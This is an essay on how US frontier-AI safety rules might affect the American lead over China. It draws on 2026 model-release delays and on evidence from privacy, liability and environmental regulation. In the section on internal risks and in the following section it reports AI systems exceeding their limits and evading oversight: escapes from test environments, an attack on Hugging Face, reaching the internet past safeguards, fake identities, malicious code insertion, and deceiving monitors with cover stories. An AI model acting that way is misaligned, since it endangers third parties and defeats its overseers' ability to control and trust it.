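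A report showing that one company had skipped a test could also lead others to skip it. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, although the experiment cannot establish that seeing the rival's choice caused this.

A disclosure law can reduce these risks by making companies' safety practices public while keeping the capabilities of unreleased models confidential. The three state laws nearly do this already. From 2028, Illinois's audits will also help competitors, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety framework without revealing how capable its next model is.

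## Delayed releases and continued research

A release limit makes customers wait for a model, whereas disclosure laws let a company sell it on the day it publishes its tests. During the wait, the company's own staff can keep using the model and start building the next one. The United States has no general release limit, so the evidence comes from products that companies held back because they feared misuse or trouble with regulators.

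### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to about 50 partners, who used it to look for security flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported the same day that Anthropic restricted the model because it was so good at finding such flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

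By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* (2026) reports that on 9 June the company released a version without the cyber capabilities. By then the public had waited nine weeks, and the company was still withholding the most dangerous capability.

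Anthropic itself counted the 10,000 flaws its partners found, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it. But Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, so the partners got a head start.

Anthropic does not seem to have lost its place in the market by waiting nine weeks. The Next Web reports that the company's June release topped every major benchmark and briefly made it the clear leader in publicly available AI. Anthropic had evidently kept developing models too, because by 12 June it had two newer ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

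That day the White House barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing a technique that allegedly bypassed Fable 5's safety controls. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, so it could have interrupted research as well as sales. A government that wants to delay only the product needs to write a narrower order.

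### Models that stay inside the company

In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, generating data and multi-step tasks. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. Model 2's improvement was noticeable, though smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

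OpenAI delayed its Astra model that same month because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly but initially limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). By then the delay had lasted at least three weeks.

By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. Some people at the companies wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all. Mills does not say how long the companies had held the models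 back. Researchers were already using them, and an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

A company's release dates are a poor guide to the pace of its research. Suppose a company that usually waits one month between finishing a model and selling it starts waiting four. Outsiders will see progress pause for three months and then resume at the old pace, even though the company's research never slowed.

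### Late launches in Europe

Companies have also launched AI products elsewhere while Europeans waited.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's chatbot Claude | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI, an assistant inside Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
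| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

Part of each delay may be routine, since companies often launch at home first. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open up to rivals. Meta postponed its European launch in June 2024 after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so none of these cases shows how long a safety test would take.

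Meta kept developing models throughout and released Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 before its assistant reached the EU. However, the dispute delayed its training on Europeans' public posts by about eleven months, so a privacy rule can affect a lab's research more than a ban on sales does.

The best evidence on market share comes from Apple, and it is ambiguous. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors in January 2025 that the iPhone 16 had done better in countries with Apple Intelligence than in those without it. But the countries without it included China, where Apple also faced strong local competitors. In the last quarter of 2024, sales in Apple's European segment, which also includes India, the Middle East and Africa, rose by 11%. If the lack of Apple Intelligence drove European buyers away, the loss was too small to stop the segment's sales from growing.

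### Where the spare computing power goes

A laboratory can run research on chips that customers are not using. In Gan's model, half of a laboratory's compute normally goes to capability research, and Gan assumes in a paper on dividing up compute that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute behind it. If a release limit let the laboratory raise the research share from 50% to 65%, research would have 1.3 times as much compute and would go √1.3, or about 1.14, times as fast. Over a six-month delay, this would bring research forward by about 25 days, so a rule meant to slow the race would speed up the part of it that matters most for national position.

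The gain in research speed is probably smaller. Delaying a new model doesn't free the chips that serve the old ones, and Anthropic says in a filing quoted by Gan that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. It could therefore sell more use of its older models instead of moving chips to research. Customers may also use less compute than the estimate assumes. Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers. If all of that were capability research, withdrawing every paid product would speed up the laboratory's research by only 17%.

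Delaying a release frees compute for research, but the lost revenue reduces how much compute the laboratory can buy later. If research's share of compute rises from 50% to 65%, research still gets less compute than before once the laboratory's total falls by more than about 23%. The extra research can start immediately on chips the laboratory already has or has contracted for, while the lost sales reduce later purchases. A short delay is therefore more likely to speed up research, and a long one to slow it down.

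Besides paying, customers find mistakes that testers miss, and some of their conversations can become training data. Glasswing's partners could report mistakes too, but 50 organisations encounter far fewer situations than millions of users do. A cautious company also risks losing customers to a competitor with a more capable model (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.86% on 30 November, the day it disclosed that it had paused general releases and delayed its next training run, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because technology stocks were recovering and Anthropic was joining major share indices. It still makes a collapse in fundraising seem less likely, at least for a pause of weeks.

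### Advantages and losses for the country

A government can use a model that hasn't been released to the public. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a June report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. An executive order that month provided for government access to new models, although companies could refuse. For cyber operations, a withheld model may be more useful to the country than a released one, because rival states cannot buy it and potential targets cannot use it to fix their software. This benefit depends on cooperation between companies and the government, and Anthropic and the government were quarrelling publicly that same month.

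Withholding a model from the public also gives competitors fewer of its answers to train on. A developer can monitor fifty vetted partners much more easily than a public service that anyone can join under a false name. If Chinese developers depend on this kind of training, called distillation, a release limit would slow them as well, though nobody knows by how much.

The main loss from delaying releases is sales. If one American company delays a model, many of its customers can move to another American company, and the country loses little. If a law delays all of them, customers may switch to a Chinese model instead. Suppose the best American model on sale is four months ahead of the best Chinese one, and American companies release nothing stronger for six months. Chinese models would catch up after four months and be the strongest available for the last two. Businesses that install Chinese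 open-weight models during those two months may not return when American releases resume.

By then the delay would also have stopped protecting the public, because anyone could download an equally capable model. A general release limit should therefore be shorter than the lead in public models, measured for the dangerous capability in question. The nine-week delay for Mythos Preview was well within that lead.

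### Risks that remain inside

A release limit protects people from customers who misuse the model, but it does little about accidents in the laboratory. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before they were available to customers. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes from internal test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

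Keeping a model off the market removes only part of the risk from its use, because the developer's employees still use it. Delay does not reduce the risk of training a stronger model, and if chips freed by the delay speed up research, that risk arrives sooner. A model that writes code and generates data for its successor could also pass on its faults.

Some faults may be hard to detect because, researchers told Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a deceptive cover story. An Anthropic spokesperson told her more generally that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

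### Limits on research itself

Companies have occasionally slowed research too. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports.

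In the November essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei proposes a law imposing limits of this kind. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The law would apply to companies at or near the frontier and be based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists the principles along with most of the company's own measures.

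| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic says it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and internal training | Agreed in October to assessment by METR |
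| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the laboratory with access like an employee's | Begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve later ones | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks and paused general releases |

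Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. This is a negligence standard, the less effective of the two liability standards at slowing the race.

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei notes that AI companies have used models for years to write code and make chips more efficient, and he does not want to ban that. In passages Häggström quotes, he describes the waiting period as a way to separate this routine help from a model that designs its successor with no human involved. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

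How much a wait slows research depends on how much the new model would have helped. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI assistance. Losing all of that assistance for 14 days would delay progress by about a week. In practice, researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days. The table applies this formula to a laboratory that trains three generations of models a year.

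| Speed with the new model, relative to the old | Yearly cost of 14-day waits | Yearly cost of 60-day waits | Yearly cost of 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 1.5 times | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 2 times | 21 days | 90 days | 135 days |

The limit slows research only slightly while each new model helps a little, but slows it more as models take over the research. That later stage is when Amodei most wants to slow down. In the bottom row, 90-day waits would eliminate a four-month lead within a year if Chinese laboratories did not slow down. They could also reduce an eight-month lead to less than four months.

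Checking compliance would be difficult. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work somewhat like the supervisors that governments place inside large banks, and they could see which model each research team was using. Anthropic's own rule lets a new model do safety work during the 14 days, provided it is safe enough for internal use. But Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can advance capability. For example, a tool that finds errors in a training run could make the next model both safer and stronger. A laboratory might also avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, unless the law measured their combined improvement.

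A release limit can apply to every company that sells in the American market. A limit on internal research would bind mainly domestic companies, and American evaluators could not inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou. The objection that limits would help rival nations is therefore much stronger against research limits. David Sacks has objected separately that the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in Anthropic's proposals could catch smaller developers. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, which exempts most smaller ones.

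Anthropic's voluntary steps are easier to reverse than a law. Parekh reports that Amodei calls them experiments, and that the company has paused general releases until its filters against misuse improve. It has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which a release limit alone would not require. The company says the delay has already helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders of capability research, are moving to safety and security, joining dozens who moved earlier. Losing so many experienced researchers could slow Anthropic's capability work more than a 14-day wait does.

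Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Six weeks is between a sixth and a third of the American lead over China, but Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and other American laboratories have not promised to wait for it. Unless they do, Anthropic could lose its place in the domestic race while the delay barely reduces the American lead.

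## Evidence from other regulated industries

Rules for frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on a country's lead, so supporters and opponents argue from older industries. In August 2026 David Sacks said that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and that its queues would handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

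Economists usually try to measure such effects with a difference-in-differences comparison. If regulated firms grow by 5% after a rule takes effect and similar unregulated firms grow by 20%, they estimate that the rule reduced growth by 15 percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown equally without the rule.

### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Like the AI Act, it makes compliance a condition of access to the EU market, but economists have had eight years to study it.

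Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The apps that left had only about 3% of total usage, so users lost little. The drop in new apps could matter more, because the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which suggests that many future successes were lost as well as failures.

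The study has no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, while the share for developers in six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either the law burdened foreign and domestic developers about equally, or something else caused the exits.

Google is a plausible cause of the exits. Kollnig and Binns, in a 2022 University of Oxford critique, point out that Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at the time. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day almost two months before the privacy law took effect, while the total in Apple's store barely changed that spring. This seriously weakens the finding about exits. The finding about new apps holds up better, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store. But Apple had begun rejecting apps built from commercial templates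 in 2017, so the privacy law may not explain all of that fall either.

Developers' accounts suggest a smaller effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had left the business. These results apply more to companies that build products on AI models than to frontier developers, because legal fees that may lead a hobbyist to abandon an app are too small to stop a billion-dollar training run.

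### Investors and domestic start-ups

The best evidence that the GDPR hurt Europe's own firms comes from venture capital. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman that compared investment deals in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. The study found that the monthly number of deals for EU ventures fell 26.1% relative to American ventures after the law took effect. The relative drop was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. It was largest in the first six months.

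In a later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use less, to try to rule out other differences between the two economies as the cause. In the data-intensive European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

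These are large effects from a law that also bound American sellers. A European start-up usually finds its first customers at home, so it must comply from the start, while an American start-up can grow for years before it sells in Europe. The studies support the concern that a market-access rule burdens a country's own firms more, even if it sets the same terms for everyone.

The estimates may still be too high. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so the studies measure slower growth than expected without the law, not an absolute decline. American investment in AI also rose sharply in 2018, which could have widened the gap with Europe in data-heavy industries even without the law.

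An American AI law might deter investors less than the GDPR did. Under the GDPR, American investors could fund similar companies at home instead. Investors who disliked a new American AI law would have fewer alternatives, because most frontier developers are American and US rules already restrict American investment in Chinese AI. But those rules do not bind investors from other countries, and frontier developers need far more outside money than an ordinary start-up. A law that left investors unsure whether a finished model could ever be sold might do more damage than one with high but predictable costs.

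### Large suppliers gain ground

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected websites' use of outside companies for advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, appearing to be a user in France. One week after the law took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. The increase mainly benefited two American companies, Google and Facebook.

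Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Regulators had issued few fines that year, and none in this industry until December 2020. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group for the later months, so the evidence for the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the drop in the first week. Still, the recovery suggests that companies prepare for a deadline and then relax if nobody enforces the law. The same may happen with the AI Act if European officials don't use the enforcement powers they now have.

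Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues think this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, which makes a few European customers a disproportionate risk. An American AI company with modest European sales would have the same reason to be cautious or to leave the European market.

The cost of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, to foreign sellers appears to have been small and brief. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) covers 276,638 patenting companies outside the EU from 2011 to 2020 and compares those in industries that sell more to European consumers with those in industries that sell less. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%, but their sales did not change. The effect faded after about a year, and smaller companies bore most of it. Frey and Presidente do not claim to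 have proved that the law caused the fall.

Rules that favour large companies do not necessarily weaken a country's lead in AI, because the largest companies build the best models. In Gan's model, fewer competitors would also make the race slower and safer. But customers would have less choice, and a new laboratory with better methods might never get started. The revenue thresholds in the American disclosure laws reduce this danger by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties.

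### Less innovation or different innovation

A rule can reduce total innovation or shift the same effort to other products. Martin and von Grafenstein expected their 2026 review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, to find that the privacy law had modest effects at most. They instead concluded that it was significantly harming European innovation, although they found serious flaws in several of the best-known studies.

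In surveys of German firms, 35% said in 2019 that the law had complicated innovation, and fewer than 5% said it had helped. Yet an analysis of these surveys found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. Firms earned slightly more from products that were new to them but already on the market, and slightly less from products that nobody had sold before. A shift towards imitation would matter in a race for new capabilities, though the measured change was tiny.

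Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, studied the GDPR's effect on AI using patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. Applicants more exposed to the European market shifted toward methods that need less data. The law also appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU as a whole.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reach a more favourable conclusion from 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They find that EU patenting did not fall in absolute terms after the privacy law, the European Green Deal or the AI Act. The table compares the main estimates.

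| Source | Amount of innovation | Direction of innovation |
|---|---|---|
| German surveys, in Martin and von Grafenstein | No fall in total output up to 2020 | Sales of products new only to the firm up 1.8%, sales of entirely new products down 0.9% |
| Frey and colleagues | AI patents by EU firms down 1.1% | Data-saving patents up 1.6%, data-intensive ones down 1.5% |
| Tomić and Dragičević, all privacy patents | Up 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States | Not measured |
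| Tomić and Dragičević, "high quality" privacy patents | Up 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States | A possible move towards more valuable inventions |

The evidence in the last row is weaker than it looks. Tomić and Dragičević count a patent as high quality if its applicants come from several countries or its inventors from at least three, which may measure international teamwork more than quality. In a separate test, they built a comparison group from American and Japanese data that matched the EU's earlier record. The EU's share of privacy patents then fell 4.6 percentage points below that group's, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.25).

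Their evidence on the AI Act is weaker still. EU patents in core AI grew faster than American ones, but the comparison stops in 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. They also attribute 1.7% of the EU-US gap in research spending to regulation. That figure comes from a general index of how strictly countries regulate product markets, so it cannot isolate the effect of a privacy or AI law.

Europe was behind before any of these laws applied. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, the EU's share of the world's high-tech research spending fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013. Comparing Europe's AI companies with America's today is therefore a very poor way to measure the harm regulation does.

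Some research activity may have declined. After GDPR took effect, drug companies that had relied heavily on European trial sites started fewer trials and enrolled fewer patients, relative to companies that had not, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025). Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) that by 2020 European customers of a global cloud company stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than American customers, relative to earlier trends. Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that the law explains this, because the gap was widest among manufacturers, which depend less on personal data than software firms do.

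The privacy law restricts an input to research, so it resembles a limit on training more than a duty to test finished models. A safety rule that left developers free to use their data and chips would be less likely to reduce research.

### Liability and research spending

Liability gives a company a reason to invent safer products, but it can also lead the company to leave the market. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found both effects among American manufacturers by comparing firms with different liability costs, measured through insurance data. Higher liability went with more research spending at low and moderate costs, but with less at very high costs. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

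The study compared firms at roughly the same time, not before and after a change in the law, so other differences between industries could explain part of the result. The link was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. For AI, the effect of liability would depend largely on whether insurers can price the risk. A premium of a few per cent of revenue might encourage safety research, while unlimited, uninsurable liability could stop sales.

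High liability costs can drive suppliers out of a market, as happened with medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants from a small company called Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. It and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

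*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. Patents for the materials used in implants did not fall significantly, because the suppliers had many other customers.

If frontier AI research slowed by 36%, an eight-month lead would be gone in 22 months. But a frontier developer's position is closer to DuPont's than to Vitek's. It sells a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, so if hospitals produced little revenue and enormous lawsuits, it could refuse to serve them and continue its research. The country would then keep its lead in capability but use AI in fewer places, which is the loss that worries Bauschard.

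Liability also divided the burden between large and small firms differently than the privacy law did. Patients pursued DuPont because it had money and Vitek did not, so the larger company bore more of the burden. Congress protected suppliers of implant materials in 1998. An AI law could similarly limit the liability of cloud companies and chipmakers for products they do not control, while leaving the developer responsible for its own model.

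### The aircraft liability law

American companies shipped about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978 and about 930 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed the decline on lawsuits, many of them over planes that were decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against a manufacturer once a small aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, had promised to resume production if Congress passed such a law, and it kept that promise. Shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000.

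Cessna's decision is good evidence that liability had kept at least one leading firm out of the market. Total shipments are harder to interpret, because the economy was booming in the late 1990s and the earlier collapse also had other causes, including recession, changes in tax law and the large stock of used planes. Even after the recovery, shipments were less than a sixth of their 1978 level.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared aircraft before and after they reached the 18-year limit and found that the probability of an accident fell once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. Pilots and owners apparently took more care. This does not show that manufacturers would design equally safe planes without liability, because they had built these planes at least 18 years before their liability ended. The finding also concerns people who could prevent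 the accidents. A hospital can likewise supervise an AI system more closely, but a patient harmed by someone else's hacking agent could not have prevented the harm.

A time limit on liability would matter little for a paid AI service that its developer replaces within a year. It could matter more for open weights, because people can keep using copies for decades. A limit of several years might reassure a developer that one release will not expose it to lawsuits indefinitely, while keeping it liable during the period when the model is most dangerous.

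The aircraft industry's later history also shows that a healthy domestic market does not guarantee national control. Cirrus, an American start-up that fitted its planes with a parachute for the whole aircraft, became a leading manufacturer after the reform. In 2011 a Chinese state-owned company bought it. Looser liability had helped the industry recover, but it could not keep Cirrus under American ownership. Governments now need other laws to protect AI companies from theft and foreign takeover.

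### Environmental rules and moving abroad

A law on factory emissions binds only factories within the country, so a company can avoid it by producing elsewhere and shipping the goods back. A law on car exhaust applies to every car sold in the country, including imports. In AI, limits on internal research resemble factory emissions laws, and market-access rules resemble car exhaust laws. Most research on environmental rules and competitiveness concerns factory laws, so it tests the fear that strict countries lose their industries in the case where that loss is most likely.

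*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed this research and found that adopting strict rules first can cause small losses of trade, employment, productivity and new plants in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, skilled workers and closeness to customers affected where companies located much more than the rules did. The rules also encouraged clean technology, but the benefits did not appear to cover the regulated companies' costs. This qualifies the review of 58 studies that Abiri cites, since a rule can spur innovation and still leave a company worse off.

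Some effects are larger than the averages. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, used 1.2 million yearly records of American plants from 1972 to 1993 to compare polluting plants in counties under strict air-quality rules with plants under looser ones. Productivity at the strictly regulated plants fell by 2.6%, or 4.8% after corrections for price changes and plant closures. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. In the 20 industries where regulatory costs increased most, those costs explained more than half of the growth in trade volume, as net imports rose.

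Environmental rules have changed what companies research without clearly reducing how much research they do. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies covered by Europe's carbon market with similar companies outside it. The covered companies increased their low-carbon patents by as much as 10%, and their other patents did not fall. An AI rule might shift research towards safety in the same way, although companies must divide a limited number of top researchers and chips between safety and capability.

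Product rules that apply equally to domestic and foreign firms can still change which country leads. When the United States tightened its exhaust standards in the 1970s, Honda of Japan was the first to certify an engine that met them, while American carmakers won a one-year delay. Honda was better prepared for the law. A Chinese developer that was good at documenting and testing its models could similarly gain from an American AI rule. Consumers would have a safer product, which is the purpose of such a rule, but this would not reassure officials worried about dependence on China.

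Some parts of frontier AI research would be easier to move abroad than a chemical plant, because finished weights can cross a border in hours and a company can rent computing power in another country without building anything. Training would be harder to move, because it needs enormous data centres and American export controls restrict where the best chips can go. Researchers might move to Canada or the Gulf states, but they would be unlikely to move to Beijing in large numbers. Their departure would weaken American regulators more than it would strengthen China, unless the new host protected the weights badly.

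A loss of a few per cent also has different consequences in a strategic race. If an AI rule slowed American research by 4.8%, the larger of the two productivity estimates, the lead over China would shrink by about 0.6 months a year. A four-month lead would last almost seven years if nothing else changed. A government that expected the dangerous period to last two years could tolerate that, but it would be much less tolerable to one that believed a single month could decide who first gained a decisive military capability. Manufacturing data cannot settle that disagreement, because a steel company that falls a month behind can still catch up the following year.
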